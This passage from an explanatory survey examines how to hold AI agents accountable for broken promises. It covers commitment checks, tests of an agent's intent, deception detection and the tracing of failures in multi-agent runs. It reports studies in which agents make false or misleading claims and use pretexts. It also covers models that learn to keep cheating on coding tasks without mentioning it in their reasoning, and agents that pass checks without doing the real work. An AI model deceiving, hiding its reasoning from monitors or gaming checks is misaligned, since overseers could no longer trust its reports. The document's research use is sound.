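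Tracking the stages also seems to help agents finish their work. Removing the stages from the responsibility-centred mechanism lowered its score on a set of multi-service tasks from 72.8 to 56.6 out of 100. The mechanism has a drawback for settling disputes, though, because the agent that delegated the task decides whether the other has violated the commitment. Planner would be judging a dispute that it might have caused itself by failing to forward a notice.

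### When the two sides have different deadlines

A debtor can miss a deadline without having done anything wrong. *Exception diagnosis in multiagent contract executions* (Kafalı and Torroni, 2012) describes a shop that promises to deliver a book within five business days of the bank verifying the payment. The bank verifies it on Wednesday but doesn't tell the shop until Friday. The customer therefore expects the book by the following Wednesday, but the shop believes it has until the Friday of that week.

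In their procedure, a creditor that detects a violation asks the debtor for its version of the commitment, and the inquiry can continue to any agent that took over the work. It ends with one of two findings. "Misalignment" means the parties hold different versions, as with the book. "Misbehaviour" means their versions agree but a debtor failed to do its part, for example by giving a courier the wrong deadline. After a misalignment, the customer can accept the later date, though this suits a reader waiting for a novel better than a factory that can't run its production line until the delivery arrives.

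In the book example, the bank has promised the customer that it will verify the payment within three days, and it does. It hasn't promised anyone that it will tell the shop promptly, so the delay that caused the trouble breaks no commitment, and a search for broken promises would miss it. A fixed time such as 17:00 on Thursday avoids this misunderstanding.

*Diagnosing Commitments* (Kafalı and Torroni, 2011) shows how deadlines can also fail in combination. A bank promises a credit card within seven days of a request. It depends on an office that prints cards within three days of the bank's confirmation, and on a courier that delivers them within three days of printing. A client applies on day 1, the bank confirms on day 4 and the office prints the card on day 7. On day 9 the client still has no card, so the bank has missed its deadline of day 8. But the office was on time, and the courier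 has until day 10. The bank caused the failure, since it needed to confirm by day 2 to leave room for both three-day periods. If Supplier uses subcontractors, an investigator should add up the time each is allowed before blaming the last one in the chain.

These methods have a serious weakness when agents may be dishonest. Kafalı and Torroni assume that every agent tells the truth during the diagnosis, so a supplier that had forgotten the order could falsely claim to have understood a later deadline. Signed copies would settle the wording, but they would not show when the supplier learned that a condition had come true. The procedure also matches two commitments only if they describe the result in exactly the same terms, which language models seldom do when writing freely.

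### AECP: comparing code with a promised interface

Promises about software are easier to check, because an investigator can read the finished code. In *AECP*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a protocol in which coding agents communicate only through structured records, called artifacts, instead of free-form messages. The harness, which is the software that runs the agents, can act on these artifacts. A knowledge artifact holds a finding about some code, and the harness shows it to any agent that opens that code. A contract artifact holds a promise about an interface, the part of a module that other code uses.

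A leader agent divides the project into modules and assigns them to workers. Before a worker finishes a module, it declares the names of the module's functions and classes, how to call them and what they return. The harness then creates placeholders with those names, so other workers can write code that depends on the unfinished module. Those workers register which parts of the module they rely on.

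When the worker submits its module, the harness compares the code with the latest version of the contract. It analyses the structure of the code without running it or consulting a language model. Each comparison ends in a pass, a failure or an abstention, and the harness rejects the submission if any comparison fails. For instance, if the contract lists an attribute called "errors" but the code only creates "_problems", the harness reports the missing attribute. The worker can then correct the code or revise the contract.

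When a contract is revised, the harness notifies the workers that registered for the changed parts and prevents them from completing their tasks until they have read the new version and registered again. A worker whose module still uses the old interface therefore can't claim that it wasn't told about the change. It could still ignore the new terms, because the rule requires it to read the revision but not to adapt its code.

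Xue and colleagues tested five models on three sets of tasks in which agents build a code library from a written description. Every team had three workers and the same division of labour. The score is the average share of hidden tests that the finished code passed.

| Setup | Coordination | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | None | 0.47 |
| Free messages | Workers share files and write to one another freely | 0.41 |
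| Central integrator | Workers build separately, and a manager merges and tests their code | 0.48 |
| AECP | Workers share files and communicate through artifacts | 0.52 |

AECP scored 28.2% higher than the team with free messages and took 16.5% less time. Much of that advantage came from avoiding the harm from poor teamwork, since the free-message team did worse than one agent alone. AECP scored 10.6% higher than a single agent and used 46% more tokens. These scores reflect both kinds of artifact together. The researchers added the two separately only for one model on one set of tasks, and reported the effect on token use, so the results don't show how much the contract checks improved the code.

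In that setting, the harness rejected 16% of submissions, and 54% of projects had at least one submission that broke its contract. Workers thus often departed from interfaces they had promised in writing.

The checker can't verify that the code does what it should. It doesn't compare default values, so it would have missed the wrong default that two agents overlooked in CooperBench. It gives no verdict when the code lacks type labels, when a class inherits its constructor (the code that sets up each new object), or when another function builds the returned value. It also can't detect attributes that a program creates while running. The workers' own tests have to cover all of this.

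### Drone flights and payments

Drone operators already file declarations of intent with one another. The standards organisation ASTM (2021) covers this in F3548-21, its specification for drone traffic services. An operator describes a planned flight, called an operational intent, as one or more blocks of airspace with start and end times, and other operators plan around those blocks.

The standard provides for two kinds of monitoring. One measures how well operations keep to their plans overall, and the minimum is typically 95%. The other tracks flights in progress. A drone that leaves its declared airspace becomes "nonconforming", or "contingent" if the operator can't bring it back to the plan. The traffic services immediately warn other operators at risk, whoever is to blame. Tests by InterUSS, an open-source project for drone traffic software, check that operators can't file a flight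 as nonconforming from the start and must first declare a plan.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) included this kind of check, called conformance monitoring, in tests with six companies between July 2022 and April 2023, according to its *UFT Final Report*. The FAA's *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template* requires companies that want to provide the service to submit a report from approved test software.

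Payment systems try to prevent breaches. AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, lets agents make purchases with signed authorisations called mandates. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a Checkout Mandate covers what the agent is buying and a linked Payment Mandate covers the payment, with a receipt for each. According to the vendor Eco, the agent receives a payment credential only after the Payment Mandate is verified, and the merchant checks that the Checkout Mandate matches the order it created. A user who won't be present can sign mandates in advance that limit the agent to certain merchants and items.

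An order outside those limits should therefore fail before any money moves. If a dispute arises, the mandates and receipts serve as evidence. AP2 is meant to help payment networks establish liability, but the networks make the decision. PayPal says that the user, the merchant or the issuer is accountable, and not the agent.

Neither system fully fits Supplier's case. A mandate limits what an agent may buy but doesn't oblige it to buy anything, so an agent that makes no purchase has stayed within its limits. Similarly, a drone that never takes off endangers nobody. Supplier causes harm by failing to act, so the check has to detect that something didn't happen by a deadline.

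The drone rules do suggest a useful response. Cranefield and Oren list four remedies from research on public services: correcting the failure, penalising those responsible, paying compensation and preventing a repeat. If no haulier's booking number arrives by 10:00 on Wednesday, the software could warn Assembler and place the backup order. That would help Assembler more than fining Supplier the following week.

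### What the checks miss

Many messages between agents are too vague to check this way. If Supplier writes "I'll look into the parts", no later event can show that it broke a promise. An investigator could ask a language model to turn old messages into structured promises, but the model may add things nobody promised, as one did when extracting coding plans for Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich. It's safer for Supplier to give the details on Monday, and for Planner to refuse to rely on a promise that lacks them.

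The recipient also needs a way to observe the result. *Composing and Verifying Commitment-Based Multiagent Protocols* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2015) proves that two arrangements the parties can check separately can become impossible to check when combined. When a shop sends goods by courier, for example, the customer sees them arrive but the shop doesn't. With delivery tracking, the courier vouches for the truth of its report, and the shop agrees to treat the report as equivalent to the delivery. If the report is false, the shop will record the promise as kept, but the courier will have broken its commitment to report truthfully.

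This solution requires somebody else who can see the result. Assembler's scanner can count parts, but if Supplier promises to keep Planner's prices confidential, Supplier may be the only one who knows whether it did. Its own report that it kept the promise adds little evidence beyond the promise.

An agent can also pass a test without achieving what the test is meant to ensure. The scanner would count 400 defective parts the same way as 400 good ones. In AECP, a function that should return a list of errors could pass the contract check by always returning an empty list. A drone operator could stay within its plan by declaring far more airspace than it needs, leaving less for everyone else. Inspecting a sample of the parts would fix the first of these problems, but each extra test costs money and covers only the failures somebody anticipated.

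Even the withdrawal rule leaves a loophole. A Supplier that never meant to deliver could promise the parts every Monday to keep the order from a rival, send notice at 16:55 every Tuesday, and still be recorded as having satisfied every commitment.

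## Telling a lie from a mistake or a change of plan

At 17:00 on Thursday, the records show that Supplier promised 400 parts and did not deliver them. They would look the same if Supplier had never meant to deliver, if it had wrongly believed that it could, or if it had meant to and then sold the parts to someone else on Tuesday. These cases differ in what Supplier believed and intended on Monday, and we cannot tell that from the broken promise.

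The operator needs to know whether the Supplier lied, made a mistake or changed its plan, because each problem needs a different fix. A Supplier that was wrong about its own abilities needs a scheduler or accurate stock figures, and one that changed its plan needs a rule requiring it to give notice. Neither fix would help if the Supplier lied to stop rivals from getting orders. Its operator would then have to change its instructions or replace the model, and Planner should stop relying on its promises in the meantime.

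The difference also affects blame. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, argues that manufacturers should face a higher standard when their agents cause harm intentionally than when they cause it negligently or by accident. Investigators could read the intentions of some older agents, which stored them explicitly, but they have to infer the intentions of agents that learn from data.

### What it means for an agent to intend something

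By the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), an agent intended an outcome, roughly, if a different action would have suited it just as well had that action been certain to produce the same outcome. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance money intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway. If the fire also destroys a neighbour's car, he did not intend that, because he would have lit the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

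In simplified form, the agent intended the outcomes *Y* if there was an alternative policy π′ such that

E[*U* | π] ≤ E[*U* | π′, with *Y* fixed as it would be under π].

Here π is the policy the agent followed, *U* is its total payoff and E is the expected value. *Y* must contain no more outcomes than the inequality needs, which excludes side effects. *Y* can still contain several outcomes, because an agent may act for several reasons that would not have been enough on their own.

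Suppose that keeping the order from a rival is worth 10 to Supplier, and that a false promise costs it 2 in lost trust.

| What Supplier does on Monday | What would happen anyway | Supplier's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the false promise | Nothing fixed | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Declines the order | Nothing fixed | 0 |
| Declines the order | The rival fails to get the order | 10 |
| Declines the order | Assembler's line stands idle | 0 |

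Supplier intended to keep the order from the rival, because it would have done better by declining if the rival were going to miss the order anyway. It did not intend to stop Assembler's line, even if it foresaw the stoppage. Lawyers sometimes use a broader notion, indirect intent, which includes side effects that were almost certain, but Ward and colleagues leave it out.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate a definition of deception that builds on this one. Supplier deceives Planner about a claim if Supplier intentionally causes Planner's decision, Planner falsely believes the claim, and Supplier does not believe it. Belief is also defined by behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had seen that the claim was true, and would have acted differently on seeing that it was false. In this sense, Planner believed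 the parts would come, because it built the week's schedule around them.

An honest Supplier also tries to influence Planner's decision, since it wants the order. The promise is deceptive because Supplier did not believe the parts would come, and its other actions on Monday may show this. Supplier was acting as though it would deliver if it reserved the stock and looked for a haulier, but not if it kept offering the same parts to other customers.

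Under this definition, a Supplier that wrongly believed it could deliver did not deceive Planner. A Supplier that changes its mind on Tuesday did not deceive anyone on Monday, but it may start to do so after the sale. It then knows that the parts won't come, and if it keeps quiet so that Planner won't order elsewhere, its silence meets all the conditions for deception. The definition can also classify a careless promise as deception. A Supplier that wrote "I will deliver by Thursday" only because that is the usual reply to an order, with no plan either way, did not believe its claim.

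### Changing the situation to find the motive

An investigator rarely knows an agent's payoffs, so Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test that fixes the suspected outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the test gives the same answer as their definition if the agent acts optimally no matter how the situation changes, and departs from its alternative only for a strictly higher payoff. Language models meet these conditions approximately at best.

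The test was tried on GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. By the test, this change means the model had intended to get the user emergency help. In another case, the model translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. A likelier explanation is that the added sentence made the model recognise the material or give more weight to avoiding harm.

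The same thing could go wrong with Supplier. An investigator could replay Monday with a message saying that the rival has closed for the week. If Supplier then declines the order, that suggests it made the promise in order to block the rival. But news of the closure might also make Supplier expect a shortage and hold out for a better price. Guaranteeing the same outcome in several different ways would make the test more convincing. Ward and colleagues offer only individual demonstrations, so they give no error rate for the test.

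In November, *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) made a more systematic comparison by testing agents with and without a motive to deceive. It simulated a company in which AI agents arrange work for employees. One employee, Alice, privately refuses to work with her colleague Bob because he has harassed her. In one experiment, another colleague asks Alice for a meeting at 16:00, and Bob then proposes the same hour for the first meeting on a joint task. In eight out of ten runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, Alice's agent presented the earlier appointment as immovable and gave it as a reason not to take the task. Claude Sonnet 5 and two other models each did this in at most two out of ten runs. When Alice had no objection to Bob, agents usually asked to move the appointment, so the agents that cited it had evidently used it as a pretext.

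This comparison doesn't require access to the agent's reasoning, so outsiders can use it. With only ten runs, however, the true rate for GPT-5.6 Sol could be anywhere from under 50% to nearly 100%. The comparison also shows only how a model tends to behave, so it can't establish the motive in any one run.

### What the agent had read and what it admits

The log of what Supplier read on Monday can show that it had the information it needed. The main experiment by Taraz and colleagues suggests how much this proves. In it, Alice and another data scientist, Carol, each had to take one of two tasks, one of which meant working with Bob. Both privately refused to work with him. Their agents had instructions not to reveal private matters, while another agent kept asking them for reasons. The agents could read in the women's private messages that both were poorly prepared for the task that didn't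 involve Bob.

The researchers ran seven open-weight models ten times each, and 135 of the 140 agents acting for Alice or Carol tried to avoid Bob.

| What the agent did | Agents |
|---|---|
| Made a false claim and had acknowledged the falsehood in its reasoning | 20 |
| Made a false claim without acknowledging it | 21 |
| Misled others using only true statements | 66 |
| Did neither | 28 |

A statement counted as a false claim only if something the agent had already read contradicted it. The agent counted as acknowledging the falsehood only if it stated in its reasoning, before the message, that the claim was false or that it couldn't verify it. Mentioning the underlying fact was not enough. An agent that noted "Alice is unprepared" and later wrote that she could deliver the work had acknowledged the falsehood only if it connected the two in its reasoning. The acknowledgment still counted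 if the agent afterwards persuaded itself that the claim wasn't really a lie.

All 41 agents that made false claims had read the contradicting fact, but only about half showed that they had connected it to their claim. The rest may have lied without writing down that they saw the contradiction, or may have overlooked what they had read. Evidence that Supplier had read about the earlier sale of its stock would therefore rule out the excuse that nobody had told it, but not the possibility that it overlooked the sale.

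In *Inter-Agent Influence* (November 2026), Smith, Guo and colleagues looked for acknowledgment in agents' answers to a question asked after each run. In their main experiments, one agent tried to get another to approve a flawed request, such as computer code with a security hole. Some agents were told to use persuasion, deception or coercion, while others were not told to influence the other agent. A language model checked the agent's statements against the scenario's documents. The researchers then asked the agent whether it had said anything it believed to be false at the time, and counted a false claim as acknowledged if the agent answered yes.

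| Instruction | Runs with a false claim | Share of those runs in which the agent admitted to falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 17% |
| Persuade, without inventing facts | 57% | 32% |
| Deceive | 78% | 84% |
| Coerce | 42% | 47% |

Smith and colleagues treat the acknowledged false claims as a lower bound on deliberate deception, and the unacknowledged ones as an upper bound on hallucination. These bounds are sensible for the claims as a whole, but an admission is weaker evidence about a single claim. Agents told to deceive could admit it by repeating their instructions. Their admission rates ranged from 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a low rate may just as easily come from a model that doesn't admit its lies as from an honest one.

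Agents also confessed to falsehoods they had not told. In 2,768 runs, an agent admitted a falsehood where the checker had found none. When the researchers rechecked the statements those agents had listed, they found no verifiable falsehood in 1,973 of these cases.

An audit of 104 runs found that 23% of the checker's flags were wrong. The researchers then removed five common kinds of error, but these accounted for only about 6% of all flags, so many wrong flags probably remain. Human annotators judged 85% of the false-claim findings they reviewed to be correct. The checker also ignored claims that the documents neither confirmed nor contradicted, and such claims helped win approval in the code reviews.

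That last gap is especially serious for promises. Both studies counted false statements that a document could contradict, but on Monday there may be none that contradicts "I will deliver by Thursday". An investigator would need some record of Supplier's plans, such as an earlier promise of the whole stock to someone else.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A passage such as "We won't deliver, but this will keep the order from the rival" would be strong evidence against Supplier. Finding no such passage would be much weaker evidence in its favour.

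A model may reason its way out of its doubts before sending a false message. Taraz and colleagues found that the agent did this in 18 of the 20 acknowledged false claims, and in 12 of those it ended up treating the claim as true. One agent first reasoned that calling Carol a strong candidate would contradict the evidence, but later concluded that this was "not a lie". An investigator who read only the last lines of reasoning before the message would miss the earlier admission.

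Telling agents never to lie did not reduce false claims. In a set of 100 agents, false claims went from 28 without the instruction to 30 with it, and false claims without an acknowledgment rose from 9 to 16. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the instruction may have discouraged agents from writing down their doubts more than it discouraged false claims.

Training can have the same effect. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised a model when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. Under strong pressure, the model learned to keep cheating without writing down the plan. Google reported a similar result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (13 October 2026), from a training run that accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written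 reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the model was behaving much better than it was.

If we assume Google's two rates apply to Supplier, we can roughly estimate how much finding no trace of a lie in its reasoning should lower suspicion. Suppose an investigator starts at even odds that Supplier lied, and an honest Supplier never writes anything incriminating. If a lying Supplier leaves no trace 11.2% of the time, finding none lowers the probability of a lie from 50% to about 10%. If it leaves no trace 36.4% of the time, the probability falls only to 27%. If it leaves no trace at the rate Taraz and colleagues found for false claims, 21 out of 41, the probability falls to 34%. Lying about a delivery may leave more or fewer traces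 than taking shortcuts or making false claims, so the right figure for Supplier is unknown.

An investigator may not have access to a model's reasoning. Taraz and colleagues could not read the reasoning of Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol because the developers do not release it. Explanations that a model writes for others are no substitute. For example, the awareness scale that Shi and colleagues used for broken promises could score only what a model mentioned.

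### Rerunning the week from Monday

If Supplier's operator saved the agent's full state when it made the promise, an investigator could run the rest of the week many times and count how often the parts arrive. Cano Córdoba proposes two measures that suit this kind of evidence. The first, agency, is the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities of an outcome that any strategy could have achieved. The second, the intention quotient, shows where the agent's actual behaviour falls between them:

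intention quotient = (*P*actual − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min).

Suppose the best possible strategy would deliver the parts in 95% of weeks, allowing for fires and late steel, and the worst would never deliver them. Agency is 0.95. If Supplier delivers in 19% of its reruns, its intention quotient is 0.19 / 0.95 = 0.2, so it was hardly trying. If Supplier had no way to book a haulier, even the best strategy would always fail, so agency would be zero and we could not tell from the reruns what Supplier intended.

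Even with a low quotient, an investigator can't tell whether the agent lied on Monday or changed its plan on Tuesday, because every rerun includes Tuesday's better offer. To find out, the investigator has to change one thing at a time.

| Change to the reruns | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Tuesday's offer | Supplier usually delivers | It changed its plan |
| Add a tool for booking hauliers | Supplier usually delivers | It lacked the means |
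| Report on Monday that the rival has closed | Supplier usually declines the order | It promised in order to block the rival |

Twenty reruns without a delivery would put the true delivery rate below about 14%, with 95% confidence. That limit does not account for errors in the simulation, which could be larger. Someone has to invent replies from Planner, the haulier and the customers whenever a rerun departs from what happened. The agent may also notice that the week is staged. Taraz and colleagues found that some models suspected they were being tested but still deceived others.

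Reruns also measure a tendency, which is not quite the same as an intention. If a Supplier always sold to the highest bidder and a better offer turned up nearly every week, it would rarely deliver in the reruns, even if it had not planned on Monday to break its promise. Planner should not rely on such a Supplier, but calling it a liar would require evidence that it expected to sell the parts to someone else.

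### Readings of internal activity

A model's internal activity might reveal what its words leave out. A probe is a simple classifier that uses the numbers inside a model as it processes text to score some property, such as deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B, using examples that included contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as a model concealing insider trading. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat responses, the best probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

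Even these error rates would cause trouble if an operator screened every promise. If 10 promises in 1,000 were insincere, the probe would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 10 of the 990 sincere ones, so about half the flagged promises would be honest. A flag is stronger evidence when an investigator already has good reason to suspect a particular promise. But the 1% false-alarm rate was measured on chats unrelated to deception, and it could well be higher for honest negotiations about stock and rivals.

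It is also unclear what a probe would detect in an agent that had convinced itself that its claim was true, as many did in *Trilemma*. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered their probes' performance too weak for a robust defence against deception. Probing requires access to the model's internals, which Planner and Assembler usually lack.

### When the law treats a promise as a lie

Courts have long had to decide whether a person meant a promise. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), the directors of an English company borrowed money from the public, saying they would use it to improve the company's buildings and expand its business. They actually wanted it to pay pressing debts. The Court of Appeal held them liable for deceit. Lord Justice Bowen said a person's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". A false statement of what one intends now is therefore a misrepresentation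 of fact, even though it concerns the future.

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, has the same rule in section 530. A statement of one's own intention is fraudulent if the speaker does not have that intention. The official commentary adds that failing to perform does not by itself prove that the speaker lacked the intention, but other evidence can, such as the certainty that the speaker would not have the money to keep the promise. For Supplier, the equivalent would be proof that it had already committed its whole stock when it wrote to Planner.

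Section 530 also covers statements about somebody else's intention, but treats them differently. When Planner wrote that the parts were coming, it committed fraud only if it believed this was false, or knew that it had less confidence or evidence than it implied. An honest mistake about Supplier's intention would not be fraud.

These rules assume a speaker with a mind. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that this need not be an obstacle, because the law uses intent mainly to allocate responsibility. Courts infer intent from conduct, and they convict corporations, which have no minds. In the American case *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), the court held a man to the sale of his farm, though he claimed he had been joking, because his words and conduct had seemed serious. American statutes also allow software to form contracts without human review, and the decision to deploy the software supplies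 the necessary intent. Gervais and Nay would attribute an AI agent's conduct to the people and organisations behind it rather than make AI systems legal persons.

This argument works better for contract claims than for fraud claims. *Lucy v. Zehmer* supports holding Supplier's operator to Monday's promise whatever Supplier meant by it, but a fraud claim depends on the intention behind the promise. The operator's decision to deploy Supplier may show that it was willing to be bound by Supplier's promises, but not that it wanted Supplier to break them. To attribute fraud to the operator, a court would need a further basis, such as an instruction to keep orders from rivals by any means, or evidence of Supplier's own functional intent from tests like those of Ward and colleagues.

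The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Gervais and Nay cite as opponents, describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions. They say the law can either ascribe an intention to such an agent or judge those responsible by a standard of reasonable behaviour. The second approach would be much easier to apply to Supplier. Its operator would have to explain why it deployed an agent that could promise stock it didn't have, without anyone having to reconstruct what the agent intended. But this approach would treat an operator whose agent deliberately misled Planner much like one whose agent had a faulty stock count, and Cano Córdoba studies intention to distinguish those cases.

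Attributing an agent's intent to its operator creates the opposite problem, because an operator could be liable for fraud even if it gave reasonable instructions and could not have foreseen the lie. Employers can already be liable for an employee's fraud at work without sharing the employee's intention. Whether courts should extend this rule to software is still open to dispute. Even if they did, proving that Supplier had lied would not be enough for Assembler to recover its loss, because a fraud claim also requires that the victim was justified in relying on the statement.

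## Searching the trace for the responsible agent and step

Even proof that Supplier lied on Monday would not show that its lie stopped Assembler's line. Planner passed the promise on, Assembler cancelled its backup order, and Checker gave no warning. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for choosing among such possible causes. An investigator or a program examines the trace of a failed run (the recorded sequence of messages, inputs, tool calls and actions) to identify the responsible agent and the step that an agreed rule counts as decisive. Most of this research is meant to help developers debug teams of agents, and its rules don't always suit a dispute over a promise.

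### Two rules that name different agents

In this version of the week, Assembler's backup firm takes orders until noon on Wednesday.

| Step | Time | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday | Supplier | Promises 400 parts by Thursday |
| 2 | Monday | Planner | Tells Assembler that the parts are coming |
| 3 | Monday | Assembler | Cancels the backup order |
| 4 | Tuesday, 14:00 | Supplier | Sells the parts to another customer |
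| 5 | Wednesday, 10:00 | Checker | Finds no record of a shipment and ends its turn without warning anyone |
| 6 | Thursday, 17:00 | Assembler | Reports that no parts have come and the line is idle |

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced a benchmark called Who&When and a rule that many later studies follow. The decisive step is the earliest mistake whose correction would have rescued the run. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ(*i*, *t*) be the same run with agent *i*'s mistake at step *t* corrected. Everything before step *t* stays the same, and the later steps adjust to the correction. The rule picks the smallest *t* for which

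*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ(*i*, *t*)) = 0.

If Supplier never meant to deliver, the decisive step is step 1, because an honest refusal would have left the backup order in place. If Supplier meant its promise and changed its mind on Tuesday, step 1 was not a mistake, and the decisive step under the rule is step 4, the sale. Supplier is the responsible agent in both cases, as long as Assembler's cancellation doesn't count as a mistake. If an investigator thinks Assembler should have asked for proof before cancelling, the responsible agent in the second case is Assembler, because the cancellation at step 3 came before the sale.

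Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule in their benchmark, TraceElephant. Their decisive step is the first one after which failure is inevitable:

*t*\* = the smallest *t* such that every feasible continuation after step *t* fails.

In their example, one agent invents a fact, and a verifier meant to catch such errors misses it two steps later. They assign the fault to the verifier because the run could still have recovered until then. In the supplier trace, Checker could have warned Assembler on Wednesday morning, in time for it to reorder by noon. Under this rule, the fault therefore lies with Checker at step 5.

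The formula alone would not produce that answer. After step 5, Assembler still had two hours in which it might have asked Supplier for a booking number. Failure became inevitable only at noon, when no agent did anything. Chen and colleagues arrive at the verifier by stating in words that a mistake remains recoverable while a later agent is explicitly responsible for correcting it. To use their rule, an investigator needs a list of the agents' duties made before the run.

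Under the rule, adding a checker can also shift the blame away from the agent that made the false promise. A developer looking for the safeguard that failed might want that, but a buyer deciding whether to trust Supplier again would not. Both rules put all the blame on one step, although responsibility can come in degrees.

### Three ways to read a log

Who&When contains logs of 184 failures from 127 agent systems. The agents were trying to answer questions that required web searches, files or several steps of reasoning. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a language model, GPT-4o, could reproduce the labels.

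The model searched the log in three ways. In the first, it read the whole log and named an agent and a step. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found. In the third, binary search, it picked the half of the log that it judged to contain the mistake, discarded the other half, and repeated this until one step remained.

On the supplier trace, a model reading step by step would see "I will deliver by Thursday" before anything contradicted it, so it would probably accept step 1 and stop at the sale or a later step. Binary search needs only seven choices for a log of 128 steps, but one wrong choice permanently eliminates the right answer. Reading the whole log avoids both problems, though the model then has to find one step in a long text.

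Reading the whole log was best for finding the responsible agent, with an average of 53.5% correct. Reading step by step was best for finding the decisive step, but it averaged only 14.2%, compared with about 12% for picking steps at random. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

On the longer logs, combining two methods raised the share of correct steps from 7.9% to 12.3%. The model first read the whole log to choose an agent, then went through only that agent's steps. This used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the whole log once.

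### Fuller traces and reruns

The logs in Who&When record what each agent wrote but not everything it had read. In the supplier example, a developer would need to know what Assembler read to tell whether it ignored the condition about steel or Planner left the condition out of its message. Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When from the agents' outputs alone.

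TraceElephant's 220 failed runs include each agent's inputs, instructions and settings as well as its outputs. An attribution program that could search these full traces named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. With outputs only, the figures were 54% and 17%. In both tests, the program also had the correct answer to the task.

Chen and colleagues then let the program rerun the system from a suspected step to test its guesses. This raised its accuracy at identifying the responsible step from 30.3% to 33.3% and barely changed its accuracy at identifying the responsible agent. But a single successful rerun may be luck, so it shows only that changing the step might have saved the run.

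Early errors were particularly hard to find in Magentic-One, one of the three systems. The program found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. A false promise is likely to be an early error, because it causes harm through other agents' later actions.

### EMFA: following the error backwards

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes EMFA, a five-stage method that works back from the visible failure.

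EMFA first describes what success would have looked like, using only the original task so that the failed run can't influence the standard. It then searches the last five steps for the final answer, or takes the last step if the run reached its maximum length without an answer. If the task was to keep the line running, the failure becomes visible at step 6.

Next, a language model groups the steps into subtasks and draws an arrow from each step to any later step that uses information from it. Supplier's promise leads to Planner's message, which leads to Assembler's cancellation and then to the idle line.

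In the third stage, EMFA follows the arrows back from the failure and keeps the steps it reaches. The model rereads those steps in order and marks where an error enters, passes on unchanged, changes form or gets corrected. It separately looks for loops in which agents keep trying something that isn't working.

EMFA then chooses up to two suspects from the arrows and two from the loops. It gives priority to the earliest uncorrected error that affected later work. An agent that only repeated the error is a carrier, but one that substantially changed it can be a suspect. Planner would be a carrier if it had copied Supplier's promise faithfully, and a suspect if it had dropped the condition about steel.

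Finally, the model assesses, without rerunning anything, whether a small repair to each suspect step would have prevented the failure. If several repairs would have worked, it applies fixed principles, such as distinguishing the author of a plan from the agent that carried it out.

Without the branch that follows the arrows, EMFA's share of correct steps on the longer logs fell from 32.8% to 1.7%. But the arrows show information that agents used, and Tuesday's sale did harm because nobody heard about it, so no arrow leads from step 4 to step 6. If Supplier's promise was sincere, following the arrows would lead to an honest message and miss the broken promise. EMFA also checks whether agents omitted required actions, which might identify the sale or Checker's silence, but Liao and colleagues tested it on question-answering failures rather than promises.

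### BLADE and the role of the judging model

An arrow shows where an agent got its information, but not whether the agent used it properly. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks both. For each step, its program selects up to two likely sources and determines whether the agent used them faithfully, passed on an existing error, repaired one or committed a breach, such as misreading a source or accepting an unverified claim. By that standard, Planner may have committed a breach when it turned Supplier's promise into "the parts are coming". The program then reads the whole run alongside these findings and can still name any step as the one at fault.

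BLADE uses a model called Jev, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The table compares results on the two parts of Who&When: 58 long logs from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and 126 logs of at most ten steps from teams assembled by an algorithm. None of these methods were given the correct answer to the agents' task.

| Method | Model | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step |
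|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole log, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 53.4% | 3.5% | 51.1% | 13.5% |
| Step by step, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 32.8% | 8.8% | 26.0% | 15.3% |
| EMFA, Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
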